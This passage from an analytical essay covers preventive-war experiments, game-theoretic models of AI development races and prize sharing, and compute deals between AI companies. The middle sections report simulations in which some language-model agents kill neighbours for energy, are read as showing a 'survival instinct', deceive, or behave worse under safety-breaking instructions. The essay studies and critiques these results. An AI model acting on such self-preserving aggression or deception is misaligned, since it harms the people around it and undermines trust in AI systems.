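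The declining player can therefore expect 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens from fighting at once. The rising player can offer at most 10 at the first stage, and can't credibly promise more at the second, because by then the declining player can expect only 1 token from fighting and will have to accept almost any offer. A declining player who cares only about the expected number of tokens should fight at once, even if offered all 10. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described.

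Abbink and colleagues compared this with two other treatments. In one, the declining player wins only 70% of first-stage fights, so fighting is worth 9 tokens and an offer of 10 is enough to prevent it. In the other, the declining player again wins 80% of first-stage fights, but the rising player's second-stage offer is binding.

| Treatment | Expected payoff from fighting first | Predicted first-stage fights | Actual first-stage fights | Fights after a high offer |
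|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift in power | 11 | Always | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller shift in power | 9 | Never | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Binding offers | 11 | Never | 44.3% | 31.8% |

A high offer here means 10 tokens at the first stage in the first two treatments, and at least 11 tokens in total in the third treatment.

People fought more often when fighting was worth more, as theory predicts. After an offer of 10 tokens, they fought nearly twice as often when fighting was worth 11 tokens as when it was worth 9. But this difference was much smaller than theory predicts. More than half of those who should have fought after an offer of 10 did not, and a quarter of those who should not have fought did.

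Players may have held back partly because they disliked risk. They started each round with 5 tokens, so accepting an offer of 10 left them with at least 15, while fighting left them with 20 or nothing. But each token was worth only a fifth of a yuan, and there were 20 rounds, so a single defeat cost little. Abbink and colleagues suggest that an offer of 10 may also have seemed fair because it was half the total.

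Fairness probably explains some of the fighting too. In the first two treatments, 11% to 12% of the declining players who reached the second stage fought, although this never maximized their own earnings. They fought mostly when the total offer was below 10 tokens. Binding offers also helped less than they could have because the rising players offered fewer than 11 tokens in total in 42% of cases.

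Those unprofitable fights roughly indicate how often people attack against their own interests. An 11% risk of attack would end the peace between the equal partners from the earlier example if they lost 20% of the prize in each failed round, but not if they lost half. The comparison is loose because the students who fought were usually responding to a poor offer, and a partner with half the business has no such grievance.

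Players fought less often in further treatments that let them talk freely before each round or play repeatedly with the same partner. When fighting cost 9 tokens instead of 5, they almost stopped fighting at the first stage if the offer was large enough. When it cost 1 token, they fought more. People in these experiments respond to the cost of fighting much as the models of damage predict, but their behavior doesn't change at a sharp threshold.

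### Gifts to a possible attacker

None of the experiments described here varies only τ, the fraction of the loser's share that the winner takes, so they cannot test the predictions about partial transfers. A fairly simple direct test would have equal partners play at several values of τ, with a small fixed cost for striking first, and check whether attacks stop when τ is below the limit predicted for risk-neutral players.

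The closest existing evidence comes from contests in which the winner can take the loser's resources. Abbink and colleagues mention one by Lacomba and co-authors (2014). Reddmann (2024), in *Peaceful Alternatives to Asymmetric Conflict*, tested whether a defender can buy off an attacker in such a contest.

Reddmann's first experiment had 144 online participants, who played 15 rounds in 72 fixed pairs of one attacker and one defender. Both started every round with 30 money units and decided at the same time how many to spend on attack or defence. If the attacker spent more than the defender, the attacker took everything the defender had left. Otherwise, both kept whatever they had not spent. In half the pairs, the defender could first give the attacker some money, with no promise of peace in return.

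| | No gifts possible | Gifts possible |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's spending on the fight | 16.2 | 10.7 |
| Defender's spending on the fight | 18.8 | 12.2 |
| Successful attacks | 35% | 34% |
| Attacker's earnings | 18.8 | 27.4 |
| Defender's earnings | 6.2 | 10.0 |

An attacker who never spent anything would have earned at least 30 units in every round. Greed evidently played a part in the attacks, but attackers earned less than this on average, even in the pairs where gifts were possible. Reddmann notes that people spend too much on fighting in many contests of this type and suggests that they may care about doing better than the other player. For example, an attacker who ends a round with 19 units has earned less than by spending nothing, but still has more than a defender with 6.

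Fighting became less intense when gifts were possible, but attackers did not spend less on average in the rounds when defenders gave them something. Defenders made gifts in about a fifth of rounds, giving about 9 units on average. In those rounds they also spent about 4 units less on defence, apparently expecting the attacker to hold back. Attackers succeeded in 48% of rounds with a gift, compared with 31% of rounds without one.

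This average combines two opposite responses. Of the 23 attackers who ever received a gift, 11 spent about 7 units less in rounds with a gift, while 12 spent about 7 units more. In a second experiment, attackers who cared more about other people's earnings were more likely to respond to a gift by holding back. Giving a gift is therefore risky, because its effect depends on the attacker.

In Beviá and Corchón's model, a payment can prevent war because it gives the recipient more to lose. That reasoning does not apply to Reddmann's contest, where defenders could stop an attack but could never take anything from the attacker, so a gift gave the attacker nothing more to lose. A gift reduced what the attacker could win, but it also left the defender with less money for defence. An attacker who won after accepting a gift still took everything that remained, so the fight was winner-take-all with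 or without a gift.

### Language models that can kill for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had language models control agents in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents compete for food. Agents use up energy and die when they run out. They can share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions describe these rules but give the agents no goal.

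In the harshest test, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stays still uses one unit per step, so taking the other's energy could roughly double its remaining life. Killing the neighbour also removes a possible attacker. Greed and fear therefore both favour a strike, and the test results can't be used to tell which one motivated it.

GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%. The other five models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials. In one trial, an agent announced its attack with the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive."

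Masumori and Ikegami say that only larger models were aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are also larger models, and they never attacked. The samples were also very small. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the reported averages and spreads fit six trials per model. The versions tested date from October 2024 to May 2025 and have since been replaced several times.

When one added sentence told the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 50% to zero according to the table of results, although the text describes the opposite change. Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time.

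The extra sentence did not change the consequences of an attack. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the fall in GPT-4o's attack rate as a sign of a genuine survival instinct that the word "game" suppresses. A simpler explanation is that the models continue different kinds of story in different ways. With six trials per version, the change from five attacks to one could also be partly luck. By the author's calculation, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

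*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also studied competition for food. A model controlled a robot that shared a small town with two characters presented as human, and each of the three started with 15 units of food. No robot killed anyone in the three runs per model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, committed about four ethical violations per run, including deception, while GPT-4o committed none. Instructions designed to break a model's safety training increased bad behaviour, and cooperative instructions reduced it.

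The robots did not play the game well, however. The one controlled by GPT-4o starved after two days on average, with 12 of its 15 units of food uneaten, so its behavior is weak evidence of how scarcity affects aggression.

### Models told to be selfish

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a prehistoric hunter-gatherer society, mostly with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. Each simulation began with eight agents instructed to survive and reproduce. Two cared only about themselves, two about their relatives, two about anyone who cared about others in return, and two about everybody. Agents could share food, hunt together, rob each other or fight.

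When food was scarce and agents could see each other's type, some selfish agents attacked other selfish agents pre-emptively. They reasoned that another selfish agent would never help them or share food, and so was a deadly competitor. Agents who cared only about relatives also attacked selfish agents before being attacked. Agents who cared about everybody did not see the others as threats in this way and did not join the attacks. Selfish agents survived to the end in only one of the four runs.

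This looks much like the deliberate attack in Schelling's model, in which a calm player strikes because of what it believes about the other. It also recalls Brams and Kilgour's anti-golden rule. But Zhou and colleagues describe such killings as rare, and they ran this setting only four times. They also stress that each agent's behaviour follows from the moral type in its instructions. The simulation therefore shows that GPT-5-mini, when told to be selfish, can reason its way to a pre-emptive strike, but not whether it would strike first without that instruction.

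### A race for a prize of 100

The most recent of these studies compares models with people who played the same game. The game has a winner-take-all prize, and each player has to decide whether to hold back when a rival might not. It is not a duel, because players cannot attack each other.

The human data come from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which reports an online experiment where two participants play rival technology developers. In every round, each player chooses either Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5 and has a higher immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever is ahead at the end gets 100, and players who tie get 50 each.

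The winner then risks losing everything, including what they earned along the way. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Tied players face the same risk, but a player who finishes behind does not.

A small lead is tempting, according to the author's calculation. If both players always choose Safe, each can expect about 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once, while the other never does, wins the race. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that player's chance of losing everything is at most 18%, so the expected payoff is at least 87. But the rival can speed up too, and if both choose Unsafe in every round with the same maximum risk, each can expect only about 7.

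Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared 340 people with seven language models, using 60 complete sequences of moves from each model. These are the shares of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

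Claude Opus 5 was among the strongest models available in July 2026, but most of the others are small, cheap versions of larger models. Choosing Unsafe in this game only means moving faster at a risk to oneself, so GPT-5-nano and the Claude models, which had low rates of Unsafe, might still attack a rival in a different game.

Pham and colleagues found that people varied far more than any single model. When they sorted the sequences into 11 common patterns, people produced all 11, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two, both of which began with the two players choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people but responded differently to the other player. The rival's last choice best predicted whether a person would choose Unsafe. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after the rival did, and also when they were behind.

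People responded to risk less than theory predicts. In a model where successful strategies spread through a population, Unsafe choices fall from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. In the human experiment, the rate of Unsafe choices did not clearly differ between those two levels. Similarly, in the preventive-war experiment, a change in payoffs that was predicted to reverse people's behaviour had a much weaker effect.

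### Wording and payoffs

Some of the language models responded to the payoffs in the race game. The best predictor of Unsafe choices was the level of risk for two of the Gemini models, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the rival's last move for Claude Sonnet 5. The grid-world experiment doesn't show whether attacks depended on the payoffs, because the two-agent test never varied the starting energy or the reward for killing.

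The effects of wording are easier to see. In each row of this table, the payoffs stay the same and only the text changes.

| Model and game | Change in the text | Attacks or Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, grid world | Adds that the agent is a player in a game | 83% → 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, grid world | Adds the same sentence | 50% → 50% |
| GPT-5-nano, leading a race of three to five players | Describes a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one | 6% → 63% |
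| Qwen2.5-7B, two-player race | Tells a different story about the same rules | From 0% to about 33%, depending on the story |

The change for GPT-5-nano is the least surprising, since a model playing a risk-loving executive ought to take risks. The other changes are harder to justify. In one test, Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. When P meant Safe, six of the stories produced different behaviour from a neutral description, by up to 34 percentage points, but none did when Q meant Safe.

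Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. We can therefore learn little from its choices about how payoffs affect behaviour, even when those choices look sensible. Larger models may do much better, but Pham and colleagues did not include them in this test.

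## Would sharing the prize slow a race between AI developers?

In the race game that people and language models played, the winner's risks could not harm a player who finished behind. But if one company or country deploys an advanced AI system that nobody can control, its rivals could suffer as much as it does. In an AI race, firing first means deploying first, which is not an attack on the rival but may still leave it with nothing of value.

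Many models of such races build on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), precautions slow a developer down in this model, so competition leads developers to skimp on them. The danger grows when developers know too much about each other's progress and shrinks when winning brings less of an advantage, so sharing the prize should help. Later models differ on how much sharing is needed and on whether developers also slow down when the possible catastrophe is worse.

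### Why the cost of catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The AGI is worth V. The leader, whoever deploys first, pays an investment cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value while the leader gets the rest. With probability 1 − π a catastrophe occurs and each player loses D. Spending more time on safety research raises π.

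The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player who expects the rival to deploy compares these two. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it drops out, and the player prefers to lead once V reaches

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". The severity of the catastrophe does not affect the choice, because following gives no protection from it.

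A player who could get 0 by staying out would wait longer, until V reached (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). In the range between the two values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", a player deploys even though its expected payoff is negative. Someone deciding for both players would count D twice and wait until V reached (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π.

The author calculated these thresholds for a winner-take-all race (S = 0) with an investment cost of 10 and a 20% chance of catastrophe:

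| Value of the AGI at which | Catastrophe costs each player 200 | Catastrophe costs each player 400 |
|---|---|---|
| leading beats following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| leading is worth more than 0 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| deployment benefits the two players together | 112.5 | 212.5 |

Doubling the cost of catastrophe does not delay deployment at all, but it doubles the width of the suicide region from 50 to 100.

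Tan proposes two ways to delay deployment until it benefits the players together. One is to give the follower a share of at least

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example with a cost of 200, this is 40/90, or 44%. In a timing duel, a second prize delayed the first shot only if whoever fired first incurred a penalty. The same is true here, with the investment cost as the penalty. If deploying were free, both players would want to lead at once whenever the follower's share was below half. S* is close to half when the expected cost of catastrophe is much larger than the investment, so a small payment to the follower would achieve little.

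The other way is to make the leader alone liable for an extra 2D, or 400 in the example, if there is a catastrophe. The extra cost does not cancel because the follower never pays it. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, and thinks liability would work best for disasters that society survives. A smaller liability would still delay deployment somewhat.

The proposed collateral could perhaps be smaller. In Tan's formula, the leader loses the collateral only after a catastrophe, but the text describes a deposit that a developer forfeits for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. By the author's calculation, a guaranteed loss of 80 would delay an uncertified deployment as much as a 20% chance of losing 400.

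The cancellation also requires both players to be equally careful, or at least to think they are. Suppose a developer believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. If a catastrophe means a loss of 200, the developer expects leading to reduce its loss by 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is more than the investment of 10. It would deploy even if the AGI were worthless. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so a frightening accident could speed up a race between developers who each believe their own AGI would be safer.

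### If the rival might hold back

Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default and gives no payoff for the case where neither player deploys. The following example, which is not Tan's, adds one. The prize is 100, the chance of catastrophe is 0.2, and each player loses 200 if one occurs. There is no investment cost. If both players hold back, each earns 20, perhaps by selling weaker but safer systems.

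Under winner-take-all, the leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 and the follower's is −40. Mutual restraint gives each player 20, so a player gains by deploying even if the rival would hold back. With a 60/40 split, the leader's expected payoff falls to 8 and the follower's rises to −8. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, because a player who breaks it gets 8 instead of 20.

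Under winner-take-all, if the loss from a catastrophe rises to 400, the leader's payoff is 0 and the follower's is −80. Restraint can hold here too, but a player who expects the rival to deploy still races, because leading is better than following by 80, the same difference as when the loss was 200.

A player does better by deploying if the probability that the rival will deploy is above the value in the last column of this table. If both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first.

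| Prize and cost of catastrophe | Leading | Following | Chance of deployment that justifies racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all, 200 | 40 | −40 | Any |
| 60/40 split, 200 | 8 | −8 | 60% |
| Winner-take-all, 400 | 0 | −80 | 33% |
| Winner-take-all, 1,000 | −120 | −200 | 78% |

A worse catastrophe removes greed as a motive and makes restraint less fragile, but a player who is certain that the rival will deploy will still deploy. Sharing the prize reduces fear directly by narrowing the gap between leading and following from 80 to 16. An equal split would eliminate the gap.

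This explains most of the apparent conflict between Tan and an earlier RAND model. Tan reports that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) found that cooperation is stable when the risk outweighs the first mover's advantage. That result concerns greed, whereas the cancellation effect concerns fear. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the players in the RAND model choose before the race begins. But two players who are already racing could also stop if each expected the other to, so their expectations of each other seem to matter more than when they choose.

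Roussel and colleagues get both results from a single model of a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Two states each decide whether to race or pause. If losing control of the AI would do enough harm, each pauses whatever the other does. If the harm would be somewhat smaller, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same, and if it would be smaller still, both race. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. When the winner's advantage is smaller, less harm is needed to make a mutual pause stable.

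Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that the room is growing because experts and the public are increasingly worried about AI. The model depends on what governments believe, though, and public worry is only indirect evidence of that. The model also assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of researchers. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban of this kind.

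### Firms that can slow down at any time

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to "pace the frontier" so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-maximizing firms would do this without government intervention.

In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could occur that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk can grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

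The harm from a disaster does not cancel out here, because the leading firm controls the danger. If it pauses, safety research can catch up, and both firms are safer at least until the rival reaches the same level. In Tan's model, a player who waits does not reduce the danger, because the rival deploys an equally risky system instead.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance only as fast as safety research does. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which summarizes the risk of disaster that racing firms face:

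- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone if the other is determined to race. Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. This result is stronger than the one from the simple example, where a player certain that the rival would deploy always raced.

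Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms that match its speed give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

The author used these cutoffs to work out what sharing would do. Suppose a scheme lowers α and β by 0.5 each. Profits then depend less on who is ahead, but progress by both firms together is worth as much as before. The lower cutoff stays at 0.5, while the upper one falls from 1 to 0.75. At an effective hazard of 0.9, racing is an equilibrium without the scheme but not with it. At 0.4, the scheme makes no difference. Sharing can stop a race driven by the firms' fear of each other, but not one in which both firms would rather race together than pace together.

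### How soon must a rival notice?

A firm that has agreed to slow down may be tempted to speed up in secret. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay L between developing a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that starts racing gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival can respond. If the rival then races too, both move at the same speed, so the lead is permanent.

This table gives the longest delay at which the threat of a race still deters cheating. The author calculated it from their formulas, assuming a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of disaster whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

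| Effective hazard | α = 2, β = 1 | With sharing (α = 1.5, β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing never holds | Pacing never holds |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | Any delay |

When the hazard is only slightly above the lower cutoff, the firms have to notice cheating almost immediately. Sharing the prize gives them more time because a lead gained by cheating is worth less. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help detect cheating sooner.

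Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", look at the same problem between states. These guarantees are devices built into AI chips that can prove how someone has used them, or restrict how anyone can. If both states keep their agreement, each gets 1. If one cheats, they race, and with some probability the race ends in catastrophe. Otherwise the winner gets U and the loser gets nothing. Cheating does not pay if

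U × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (cheater's chance of winning) < 1.

When winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state should cheat only if cheating gives it at least a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection keeps the chance closer to 50%. If winning is worth 2, however, a chance of 56% is enough. If the chance of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/U, cheating never pays. (The report misprints this limit as 1/U.)

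Sharing the prize would help in this model too, but less than the fall in the winner's prize suggests. If the winner gets 1.5 and the loser gets 0.5, instead of 2 and nothing, the author calculates that a state needs a 61% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. The threshold would be 74% if the loser still got nothing, but a state that cheats and loses also receives the loser's share.

Aarne and Petrie describe a trade-off between two kinds of agreement. If the chips only report violations, a state that cheats gains little before its rival finds out, but both states then have large amounts of unrestricted computing power to race with. Cheating is much harder if the chips block violations, but a state that finds a way around the block could build a big lead while its rival is still bound by the rules.

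Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict the case for transparency. This is probably because developers in their model choose only once, so they can use the information to decide how much safety to sacrifice but can't respond if a rival speeds up. Tan expects monitoring to calm developers while their rivals are far from deploying, but to cause a sprint when a laggard sees that the leader is nearly ready. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize sharing.

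### How much slower would the race be?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the delay. In the paper, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the programming behind AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys all three.

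When the labs race, they put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximizes the labs' total payoff would cut this share to 0.06%. Takeoff would then last 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The share has to fall this far because the labs' computing power doubles every six months. Halving the share from 50% to 25% would delay the end of takeoff by only about four months.

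Labs in this model race because they are competing for the prize and because each bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds for the industry. (In Tan's model, a player choosing between leading and following ignores the shared danger entirely.) The two reasons reinforce each other, so the contest's importance depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes 39%, for an average of 65%. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe under racing. If that chance is 25%, the average falls to 44%.

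One of Gan's checks is equivalent to prize sharing, though the paper does not model sharing directly. Each lab is worth 1 at the end of takeoff, and the winner gets an extra prize worth 3. If the labs had to divide half of that prize equally, the winner would end up with 3 and the others with 1.5 each. This would have the same effect on their incentives as halving the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is the case Gan tested. Dividing the whole prize equally would remove the contest.

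| Rule | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs share half the prize equally | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| Labs share the whole prize equally | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The author calculated the 29 months from Gan's formula. On these figures, sharing half the prize would remove more than a third of the risk that a common rule would remove, and sharing all of it would remove about nine-tenths.

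These results describe an imagined scenario and are not forecasts, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The 18 months and the 75% come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would put 50% of their computing power into research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that figure, so the model can't show whether the prize really makes labs race that hard. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no contest strength produces the assumed 50%. The model also holds safety research fixed and leaves out what labs earn from customers along the way.

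Labs could also share their discoveries instead of their profits. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, Gan finds that all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Every finding would make every lab's systems more capable, so no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, which restores some of the competition. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

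The common rule achieves much less if only one lab adopts it. The other two then cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

### Would the winner pay?

The best-known proposal for sharing the prize is the "windfall clause," a promise AI firms make in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Tan recommends a treaty version that guarantees the second mover a payment.

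The effect of sharing depends on who receives the money. The original proposal aims to spread the benefits of AI for the common good, so much of the windfall would go to the public instead of the rival. That reduces what the leader gains without improving the follower's position, so in Tan's model a payment to the public has to be twice as large to have the same effect, by the author's calculation. In the earlier example, it would have to be 89% of the prize instead of 44%. If 40 of the prize of 100 goes to the public, the leader's payoff is still 8, but the follower's is −40 instead of −8. Greed is no longer a motive, but a 33% chance that the rival will deploy is enough to justify racing, compared with 60% when the rival gets the money.

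The winner also has to keep the promise to share. Suppose again that the players agree on a 60/40 split, but the winner might keep everything. Leading is then worth 40 − 32h, where h is the chance that the leader will share the prize as agreed. Mutual restraint holds only if h is at least 62.5%. But a developer deciding whether to deploy knows its own intentions better than anyone else. If it plans to break the promise and expects to get away with it, leading is worth 40 to it, however trustworthy it seems to others. The agreement therefore has to prevent the winner from choosing whether to share.

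That is hard to reconcile with Tan's reason for expecting a race, which is that the winner of an AGI race would dominate the loser economically and militarily. Such a winner could refuse to pay. A windfall clause that nobody can enforce doesn't change the payoffs, which is the same reason Tan gives for why voluntary agreements to pause would fail.

On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to safety controls and audits. It carries no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from speeding up. Safety requirements might even encourage labs to speed up. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety research rises from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from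 75% to 54%, but the labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%.

A payment is more credible if the players arrange it before anyone wins. Tan suggests holding a developer's liability deposit in escrow, but an escrow account can hold only money the developer already has, not the profits of an AGI that does not yet exist. Shares might work better because they are a claim on future profits. If two companies each owned 40% of the other, the follower would be entitled to part of the leader's profits without the leader having to decide to pay. Competition authorities might object, since companies that own so much of each other also have less reason to compete on price.

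No court could enforce such a claim between rival governments. A state that fell behind could collect its share only if it could still threaten the winner, and Tan's model assumes it could not.

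## Do rivals that share compute, data or customers face such a duel?

Governments may have no court to enforce a bargain between them, but AI companies do, and they trade with each other constantly. They rent data centres from competitors, train on competitors' outputs and sell models through competitors' products. Each of these ties gives one company a way to hurt another. Five questions help to tell whether it also gives them a reason to strike first, as P and Q have:

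1. Can one move disable the rival?
2. Does the rival see the move at once?
3. Can the victim answer?
4. Does the fight destroy what they are fighting over?
5. Can anyone enforce a split?

In Model I, where peace always fails, the answers are yes, yes, only if the shot misses, no and no. The author's answers for AI companies are different:

| Question | Compute | Data | Market access |
|---|---|---|---|
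| Disabling? | Only if the victim has few other suppliers | Rarely | Only if most customers come through one channel |
| Seen at once? | Yes, if the contract requires notice | Often not | Usually |
| Can the victim answer? | Yes, but new capacity takes time | Yes, once it finds out | Yes |
| Destructive? | Depends on how fast the landlord finds a new tenant | Not much | Both sides lose sales |
| Enforceable? | For the length of the contract | Poorly, since copying is hard to prove | For the length of the contract |

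### A rival as landlord

Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns Grok, a rival to Anthropic's Claude models. SpaceX's prospectus put the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deal has since grown. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus gives a maximum of $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either can leave with 90 days' notice.

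Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May 2026 that the company reserved the right to reclaim the computing capacity it leases to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. Fortune (2026) noted that the condition was not in the formal press release. Later that month, Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short lease, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He said SpaceX might need the computers if compute became very scarce, but would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

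Eviction would hurt Anthropic but probably not disable it. Anthropic has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, and the SpaceX deal is about a fifth of that, if the total includes the deal. Anthropic also buys from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it too, but Infobae reports that their contracts are mostly non-cancellable. Future commitments are only a rough guide to which computers Claude depends on today.

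SpaceX may lose little by evicting its tenant. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it told the US securities regulator that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers because compute was so scarce. SpaceX had a reason to make this claim, since it was arguing that its business did not depend on the contract and that it did not have to file the contract publicly. But if the claim is right, the same shortage would make it hard for the tenant to replace the capacity.

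Suppose SpaceX could replace 90% of a rent of $3.1 billion a month. Evicting Anthropic would then cost SpaceX $310 million a month, which it would have to recover from Anthropic's lost customers, many of whom would go to OpenAI or Google instead. If SpaceX picked up a tenth of the lost revenue, Anthropic would have to lose $3.1 billion a month for SpaceX to break even, before counting the cost of serving the new customers. That is about 80% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker bears the full cost of the attack, as in a two-player duel, but when there are several competitors, most of the gains go to the others.

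SpaceX depends on the deal too. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, up from 19.5% in the second.

Fear of eviction doesn't give Anthropic a reason to move first either, because by leaving early it would only lose the computers sooner. A better response is to line up other suppliers, and Anthropic has begun leasing data-centre capacity through its own partners.

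The short exit does not seem to be aimed at Anthropic. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) describes a 90-day exit in SpaceX's contract with Reflection, a smaller AI company, and Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026) reports one in SpaceX's contract with Google. In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts suggested that Anthropic's deal would end by mid-2027. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026), Musk then said that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts of compute, several times SpaceX's total capacity at the time. Anthropic has not announced such an order, and nobody has reported a cancellation notice. So far this looks like ordinary bargaining between a supplier and a large customer.

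### OpenAI and Cursor

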